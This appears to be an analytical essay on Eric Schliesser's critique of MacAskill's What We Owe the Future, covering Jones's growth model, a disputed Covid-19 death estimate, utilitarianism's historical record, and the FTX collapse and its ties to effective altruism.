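
Here A is the stock of ideas and N is the number of people looking for them. In Jones's simplified model, N is the whole population, because everyone works and finds ideas at the same time. The constant α sets the overall pace. λ measures how much adding people speeds up discovery, and it is below 1 if they partly duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Jones cites estimates that put β at about 3 when λ is 1.

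If ideas now grow by 1 per cent a year and the population falls by 1 per cent a year, both the population and the flow of new ideas decline towards zero. Income per person eventually levels off at only 60 to 90 per cent above today's, depending on λ and β. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet.

Schliesser thinks this model helps explain MacAskill's interest in AI, and prefers that explanation to one based on the influence of Silicon Valley donors. If progress depends on the number of minds at work and human minds become scarcer, artificial ones could fill the gap. Jones himself says automation and AI could keep living standards rising even with a declining population.

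Schliesser wrongly describes the model as a "dressed up" version of Solow-Swan, and attributes the description to one of MacAskill's endnotes. In the standard Solow-Swan model, people save and invest in capital such as machines, each additional machine adds less than the one before, and technology improves for reasons the model doesn't explain. Jones leaves out capital and explains technology by the number of people looking for ideas. Economists call his version in which ideas get harder to find a semi-endogenous growth model. The mistake is a little awkward because Schliesser accuses MacAskill in the same post of "epistemic trespassing", or straying into other people's fields. But most of his argument still holds, because in both models ordinary policies can permanently raise the level of income without permanently raising its growth rate.

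### Educating the world to Swiss levels

This difference between levels and growth rates matters for Schliesser's best economic point. MacAskill warns that in a world with a shrinking population, progress would be as slow as if all of today's new technology came from Switzerland. Schliesser replies that Switzerland is small but very well educated and inventive, and asks what would happen if much of the world reached its level. He suspects that MacAskill and Jones ignore this possibility because in their model the benefit is a one-off.

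Jones's equation can give a rough answer if N is the number of researchers. Suppose that ideas are growing by 1 per cent a year, that better education then multiplies the number of researchers by ten overnight, and that the number stays constant afterwards. With λ = 1 and β = 3, the results are as follows.

| Years after the change | Ideas with the original number of researchers (today = 1) | Ideas with ten times as many | Yearly growth, original number | Yearly growth, ten times as many |
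|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00% | 10.00% |
| 30 | 1.24 | 2.15 | 0.53% | 1.00% |
| 100 | 1.59 | 3.14 | 0.25% | 0.32% |
| 1,000 | 3.14 | 6.70 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The larger group starts ten times as fast, but soon uses up the easier ideas. The two growth rates converge, and the larger group's stock of ideas approaches 10^(1/3), or about 2.15, times the smaller group's. One commenter under Part 3 expected each new researcher to add less because researchers would make the same discoveries in parallel. Jones allows for this with a lower λ, but the matching estimate of β is also lower. With λ = 3/4 and β = 2, the ratio approaches about 2.37.

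So Schliesser is right that the benefit is a one-off but still worth having. A permanent gain that more than doubles the world's knowledge should appeal to anyone who cares about the long term. The faster growth would also come in the next few decades, when MacAskill thinks progress is most needed. Schliesser has good reason to find it odd that the book doesn't treat the development of poor countries as an especially important goal.

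Nobody knows whether Swiss levels of education would produce ten times as many researchers, and training them would take decades. Education may also lower birth rates, which would eventually bring the population problem back. Even so, if N began ten times as high and then fell by 1 per cent a year, the stock of ideas would level off at about 3.1 times today's level instead of 1.6 times.

Jones has given the issue some attention. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* quotes a summary of another of his papers, about how many talented researchers the world has missed because of underdevelopment in China and India and barriers to women inventors. Schliesser notes that a further paper by Jones and co-authors implies that such education would be worthwhile. His complaint therefore applies mainly to MacAskill, who had this research available and drew mostly the gloomier lesson from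 it.

### Scenarios and forecasts

Schliesser also complains that MacAskill pays too little attention to the difference between a scenario and a forecast. A scenario describes what would follow from certain assumptions, whereas a forecast also includes how likely those assumptions are to hold. Jones writes that his results "are not a forecast". Besides AI, he mentions two developments that could prove the model wrong: medicine might reduce mortality to zero, or groups with many children might come to make up most of the population.

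Jones's model supports Schliesser's claim that small modelling mistakes matter more as the horizon lengthens. Families may see little difference between having slightly more and slightly fewer than two children, but in the model, having slightly fewer can lead to an empty planet instead of endless growth. Income rises by about 60 per cent before stagnating if β is 3, but by 170 per cent if β is 0.

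MacAskill puts the chance of a long stagnation at about one in three. Jones's equations cannot supply that forecast, because they contain no probabilities. MacAskill could reply that a scenario is enough, since he needs stagnation only to be possible and dangerous, but that would not support his estimate.

Schliesser is less convincing about the ultimate limit to growth. MacAskill argues that the number of atoms within reach will eventually end it, and Schliesser asks why people could not keep increasing the value they get from each atom. After 10,000 years of 2 per cent annual growth, the economy would be about 10^86 times its present size. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so each one would have to yield a million times today's world output. No law of physics defines economic value, but output on that scale is very hard to believe. A limit that far away, however, has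 no bearing on whether growth will stall this century.

### The missing source for the Covid-19 claim

In Part 2 Schliesser checks a claim about the recent past, which should be easier to support. MacAskill blames millions of deaths on countries' similar responses to Covid-19. He favours selling vaccines and running human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers to learn quickly whether a vaccine works. The idea behind the claim is reasonable, because if even one country had run such trials early, every other country could have used the results.

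Schliesser could not find a source for the number. The only citation nearby, in the previous paragraph, led him to a 2020 blog post by the economist John Cochrane. Cochrane recommends selling vaccines to the highest bidder, but he does not mention millions of deaths or argue for challenge trials. Schliesser adds that some vaccines would have failed, and that neither writer counts the harm from offering those to the public.

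Estimates from people who favour challenge trials are lower than MacAskill's figure. Marginal Revolution's *The Strange Death of Human Challenge Trials* (2021) quotes an Effective Altruism Forum post that compares six and a half months for conventional trials with a realistic two and a half for challenge trials, and puts the loss at "hundreds of thousands of lives". Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* reports a study which found that challenge trials could have brought vaccines forward by one to eight months and saved between 720,000 and 5,760,000 years of life. If each person saved had lived another ten years, that would be 72,000 to 576,000 people. MacAskill's claim covers the whole pandemic response, not only trials, so it could still be true, but he would have to show what caused the other deaths.

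*What We Owe The Future* is generally sourced with care. It has about 800 printed notes, and the longer *End Notes* on its website often show the calculations. One of these online notes mistakenly gives the future life-years in an example as 0.5 per cent of all those lived so far, when its own figures show that the past is 0.5 per cent of the future. The mistake is harmless, and readers can correct it because MacAskill provides the figures. Schliesser found no figures to check for the millions of deaths from Covid-19.

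## Utilitarianism's record, FTX and the effective altruism movement

FTX's bankruptcy revealed a far more expensive failure to check, as effective altruists learned that one of their largest donors had probably been misusing his customers' money. Schliesser then wrote a rant in which he asked what utilitarians had failed to check about their own theory.

### Sam Bankman-Fried and FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was a student when he told MacAskill over lunch that he wanted to work on animal welfare. According to a Vox article quoted in Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy*, MacAskill convinced him that he would achieve more by earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job and donating much of the income. The idea is that one banker's donations can pay several charity workers. Bankman-Fried later told the Financial Times that he had asked some charities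 whether they wanted his money or his time, and that they preferred the money by a factor of five.

Sam Bankman-Fried went into finance and started a trading firm called Alameda Research and, in 2019, FTX. In February 2022 his foundation launched the Future Fund, which MacAskill advised. The fund planned to give longtermist and related projects at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. For comparison, Crary (2023) says in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* that groups affiliated with effective altruism had come to direct more than $400 million a year in total.

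Alameda had used billions of dollars in deposits that customers thought FTX was holding, and when they rushed to withdraw their money, FTX could not pay. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A year later a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that housed several of the movement's main organisations, later agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $27 million, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

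MacAskill responded on Twitter as FTX collapsed. He wrote that if the company had misused customers' money, he was outraged, and that those responsible had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". He said the movement had emphasised honesty for years and that a clear-thinking effective altruist should oppose "ends justify the means" reasoning. He admitted that people had warned him that somebody might misuse the movement's ideas, a danger he used to find "speculative and unlikely".

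### The argument of the first post

That last remark provoked Schliesser, who thought such harms had already happened many times. He traces MacAskill's surprise to the way utilitarians think about time. They ask which available action will have the best results from now on. Nobody can change the past, so studying it seems to take time away from helping people. This makes the theory easy to adopt, because an earnest newcomer can learn a few clear principles and apply them almost at once.

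Utilitarianism's failures are also easy to forget. Schliesser says the theory has been involved in coercive eugenics, in imperialism (which its founder, Jeremy Bentham, rejected but John Stuart Mill supported) and in many failed economic policies. When utilitarians examine such disasters, he says, they blame misguided practitioners, false beliefs or the wrong version of the theory, and never ask whether utilitarian thinking itself becomes dangerous in practice. He concludes that utilitarians need to make the theory's inductive risk part of their ordinary practice. He finds it peculiar that they haven't, since they claim to count consequences and the spread of their theory has consequences.

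Suppose a movement persuades 1,000 people to earn to give, and 999 of them each do $1 million of good while the last does $1 billion of harm. The advice has done slightly more harm than good, even though it worked 99.9 per cent of the time. In Part 4, Schliesser quotes the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer making a similar point about FTX. Singer thought earning to give had done much more good than harm until FTX collapsed, but found the total "very hard to reckon up".

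Schliesser mostly asserts the history instead of demonstrating it. His best example is Mill, who understood utilitarianism well, worked for the East India Company for 35 years, and defended despotic rule over "barbarians" if it improved them. Eugenics is harder to attribute to utilitarianism, because its supporters included socialists, conservatives and clergymen, many of whom owed nothing to Bentham. Schliesser acknowledges that this history hasn't been entirely forgotten, and names Bart Schultz, who has written carefully about the tradition's less attractive past. But he complains that the people who write this history are rarely the ones who develop the theory.

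### Buchanan's study of eugenics

The best model Schliesser knows for the research he wants is a 2007 paper by the philosopher Allen Buchanan, "Institutions, Beliefs and Ethics: Eugenics as a Case Study". Buchanan argues that ethics must include social moral epistemology, his term for comparing how well different institutions produce, spread and maintain the beliefs on which people's moral judgments depend.

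An American doctor in the 1920s might have learned from professors and medical journals that "feeble-mindedness" was inherited and spreading. A doctor who believed this and wanted to reduce suffering might have supported compulsory sterilisation without having any unusual moral principles. More than 60,000 Americans were sterilised under compulsory sterilisation laws. A medical profession that welcomed criticism of its experts might have stopped the doctor even if a better moral theory might not have. Buchanan therefore thinks moral philosophers have to study professions, journals and schools as well as principles.

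Buchanan's approach fits Schliesser's argument less neatly than he suggests. Schliesser complains that utilitarians blame their disasters on the circulation of false beliefs, but Buchanan also focuses on false beliefs and how they circulate. Buchanan makes addressing this problem a task for ethics, whereas the utilitarians Schliesser has in mind use it as an excuse and move on. Schliesser also says that Buchanan's diagnosis, even if correct, doesn't cover all of the inductive risk. He doesn't say what the rest is, though that is the part that would implicate utilitarianism in particular.

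Schliesser notes that Buchanan's paper has attracted little attention. The most serious response he found is by the philosopher Katrien Devolder. He summarises it as "this time is different", because today's "liberal eugenics" leaves genetic choices to parents and involves no coercion. He objects that nobody has scrutinised this claim. One paper's neglect is weak evidence that a whole tradition ignores its past, but the question about coercion is a good one, and he returns to it in Part 4.

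### Population ethics and "good breeding"

MacAskill writes that secular discussion of population ethics was strikingly scarce before Parfit. Schliesser replies that governments and scientists have thought about the size and quality of populations for centuries. He mentions William Petty, who made the management of populations more scientific in the seventeenth century "while terrorizing the Irish", and Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, whose advances in statistics were closely connected with eugenics. He adds that societies that valued "good breeding" were usually practising a kind of population ethics.

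MacAskill can defend his claim by distinguishing population ethics from population policy. Petty wanted to know how a state could manage its people, while Parfit asked whether adding a happy person makes the world better. But the distinction also shields the new field from criticism over its history, because its defenders can attribute every old abuse to some other subject. Parfit's remark that non-religious ethics is still very young can have the same effect, since people can't judge a field by its record if it has barely begun.

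Part 4 applies the argument of the first post to MacAskill's recommendations. MacAskill encourages people to have children, partly because children grow up to pay taxes, build infrastructure and develop new ideas. He says governments should not ban abortion or limit contraception. Schliesser points out that this leaves other policies open, such as favouring the parents whose children a government expects to contribute most. Some clinics already consider "risk factors" in the parents when they offer fertility treatment. MacAskill wants his readers to vote and campaign, but doesn't say how much coercion a government that agreed with him could use.

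Schliesser infers much of this from MacAskill's silence, which he calls strategic. Elsewhere he hints that talk of future taxpayers may work as a coded appeal to prejudice in some countries. He gives no evidence that MacAskill intends either. His charge that population ethics creates "an unhealthy interest in other people's reproductive choices" is also too broad. As one commenter observed, nobody dismisses environmental ethics for taking an interest in what other people consume.

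Schliesser overlooks a passage that would have helped his argument. A commenter under his first post quoted a Business Insider article about MacAskill's chapter on stagnation, in which MacAskill suggests that cloning or genetically engineering people with "Einstein-level research abilities" could compensate for a smaller population. MacAskill discusses this as a possibility and expects laws and social norms to hinder it. Still, anyone who values children partly for their ideas has a reason to prefer some children to others. MacAskill needs a principle that limits how far governments may act on that reason, and protecting abortion and contraception is only part of such a principle.

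### Did utilitarian reasoning cause the fraud?

Schliesser complains that MacAskill blames Bankman-Fried's integrity instead of "the underlying tool", and will therefore learn nothing. In the next sentence, he writes that he is "not implicating utilitarianism in the apparent ponzi scheme". But if utilitarianism played no part, MacAskill was right to blame integrity. The two sentences are consistent only if Schliesser means that the cause was still unknown and that MacAskill should have investigated it before ruling out utilitarianism.

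A commenter called Fergus objected that nothing connected the fraud with utilitarianism, since cryptocurrency frauds are common and a man who expects to get rich can move customers' money around without a philosophical reason. The next day Fergus partly withdrew the objection after reading an account that linked the fraud to Bankman-Fried's moral views. The account also suggested that other effective altruists close to him had recognised his approach and rejected it.

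When the journalist Kelsey Piper asked Bankman-Fried whether "the ethics stuff" had been mostly a front, he agreed. Many readers concluded that he had never believed in effective altruism. But Piper had just reminded him that he once advised against doing unethical things for the greater good, and the philosopher Eden Lin argued in the comments on Daily Nous that this advice was the front. On Lin's reading, Bankman-Fried may have been a sincere utilitarian who thought the good results would justify breaking ordinary rules.

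An interview from March 2022 suggests how such a person might think. The economist Tyler Cowen described a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried said he would, with a small caveat. Each round raises the expected number of Earths by 2 per cent, so after ten rounds it is about 1.22, but the chance that anything is left is about 1 in 840. The philosopher Avram Hiller, who quoted the exchange on Daily Nous, thought Bankman-Fried had run his business in much the same way.

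At the trial in 2023, Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, testified that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and thought rules against lying and stealing didn't fit that view. Ellison was cooperating with prosecutors in the hope of a lighter sentence, but she had no obvious reason to make up what he said about his philosophy. Her testimony makes it more likely that utilitarian ideas helped him justify what he did, but it can't show that he would have been honest without them.

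None of this makes effective altruism responsible for his reasoning. The philosopher Tom Hurka pointed out on Daily Nous that a person can accept a demanding duty to help strangers and still believe it is wrong to harm some people to help others. Singer, in his 1972 article on famine, asks people to give aid but doesn't tell them to steal in order to give it. Justin Weinberg, the site's editor, doubted that the movement's leaders accept such limits without exceptions. But few people believe that doing harm is always wrong, and a rule against harm that allows exceptions for extreme emergencies still forbids taking customers' deposits.

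### A standard of rightness and a way of deciding

The philosopher Kian Mintz-Woo answered Schliesser more directly in a comment on Daily Nous. He thinks utilitarians already discuss their theory's inductive risk when they debate their long-standing distinction between a standard of rightness, which says what makes an action right, and a decision procedure, which is the method people use to choose. The right action may be the one that produces the most well-being, but people who try to calculate this each time will make mistakes, deceive themselves and lose the trust of others. They may do more good by keeping promises and telling the truth out of habit.

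In the same thread, the utilitarian philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell added an argument about evidence. Suppose 100 people each become convinced that a secret fraud would do more good than harm, and 95 of them are wrong. Anyone who reaches that conclusion should then suspect that they are among the 95, however persuasive the calculation looks. Chappell says that a utilitarian who knows how unreliable such judgments are but breaks the rule against fraud anyway is being incoherent. On this view, the rule is only a means to good results, but people still have extremely strong reasons to follow it.

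Chappell's defence is a good answer to the charge that utilitarianism recommends what Bankman-Fried did. It is less effective against Schliesser, because it depends on knowing which judgments tend to go wrong, and how often. The figure of 95 out of 100 is invented. To replace it with a real one, somebody would have to do the kind of research that Schliesser says utilitarians neglect, by studying cases in which people, including utilitarians, broke rules for the greater good.

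Schliesser acknowledges that effective altruists study why their projects fail, but he thinks this falls short of asking when utilitarianism makes people dangerous. 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers organisation, had also decided years before FTX collapsed that only a small proportion of people should earn to give in the long term. According to Fergus, some organisations in the movement had revised their lists of recommended professions to account for the harm each one does.

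If utilitarianism is the true moral standard but simple rules are a better decision procedure for ordinary people, an elite might keep the theory to itself and lie to everyone else. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick discussed this possibility, which philosophers call esoteric morality. Schliesser uses it to question MacAskill's sincerity. This is unfair because no public statement could clear MacAskill of the suspicion. Chappell rejects esoteric morality and wants philosophers to explain the more careful versions of utilitarianism to the public.

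### Does every moral theory have the same problem?

Weinberg replied that every moral theory loses its subtlety when people outside universities take it up. Philosophers have developed versions of consequentialism that respect rights or rely on rules, but the public usually gets what he calls "over-the-counter basic utilitarianism". He also argued that the Crusaders thought they were obeying God, yet nobody expects believers to give up God because of them.

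Another commenter on Daily Nous, JTD, made a stricter objection. Almost everyone weighs consequences when setting public health policy, so an official who weighs them badly is no evidence against utilitarianism. Schliesser has shown neither of the two things he would need to show: that people did harm because they used a utilitarian theory to guide all their decisions, and that another theory would have led to better results overall.

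No moral tradition has a clearly better historical record than the others. Pope Pius XI condemned eugenic sterilisation in 1930, when many secular reformers supported it. One philosopher in the Daily Nous discussion argued that utilitarians have a better record on slavery than Immanuel Kant, even though Kant's theory seems to forbid slavery in principle.

But Schliesser's argument doesn't require utilitarianism to be worse than its rivals. He says that philosophers in general assume they are blameless. Utilitarians have a special reason to examine their record, because they believe people should promote a practice only if its results are good, and teaching utilitarianism is a practice. A bad record might show that some ways of teaching the theory are too dangerous, especially when the students are ambitious young people who are about to handle other people's money, but it wouldn't prove the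 theory false.

### Money and existing institutions

Schliesser says much less about the movement's funding than some other critics do. He reminded longtermists that their community had benefited from fraud, and called it an interesting question how far "relentless mutual backscratching" between its intellectuals and Bankman-Fried had made the fraud easier. The $27 million settlement supports the claim that the community benefited. The suggestion that backscratching made the fraud easier needs separate evidence, because receiving stolen money doesn't make someone an accomplice.

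In 2022 MacAskill told Elon Musk by text message that Bankman-Fried might want to help buy Twitter. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for him, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" In his thread after FTX collapsed, MacAskill accepted that some of the goodwill towards the company came from its association with his ideas. But professional investors had also praised Bankman-Fried and put money into FTX, so effective altruists were only one source of his good reputation.

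In April 2022, Bankman-Fried described his business in terms that commentators at the time compared to a Ponzi scheme, and Schliesser thinks this should have alarmed the people around him. Stein blames "epistemic hubris" (too much confidence in one's own judgment and too little use of experts) and sees the same fault in MacAskill's book. MacAskill presents longtermists as early to prepare for pandemics, citing a funder that made its first grant in 2015 and had since given more than $100 million. Stein, who has postgraduate training in the field, replies that President Bush had announced a $7 billion plan in 2005. A movement that overstates its successes this way is also likely to miss its failures.

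In one sentence of his first post, Schliesser argues that because utilitarians start from the world as it is, they come to see working within existing institutions, "say by making lots of money trading in crypto-currency", as more promising than tackling entrenched injustice through politics. Quiggin objected that cryptocurrency enthusiasts mostly want to overturn existing institutions. That may be true, but as a donor Bankman-Fried had a conventional plan to get rich and then give the money away.

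On Crooked Timber, Schliesser recommends an earlier critique of MacAskill by the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who argued that effective altruists treat the world as a fixed background to individual choices. *What We Owe the Past* goes much further and argues that the movement's politics reinforce inequality and class conflict. A commenter on Daily Nous sensibly replied to such charges that donating painkillers doesn't amount to approving of pain.

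The reply works for donations, but it doesn't cover how donors earn their money. The economist Peter Dorman, commenting on Schliesser's first post, asked what harm people do while getting rich, including to workers, nature and public services that lose tax revenue. Earning to give is worthwhile only if the donations outweigh that harm. Schliesser doesn't pursue the question. He prefers to trace MacAskill's interest in AI to growth models, but he doesn't rule out the influence of rich donors.
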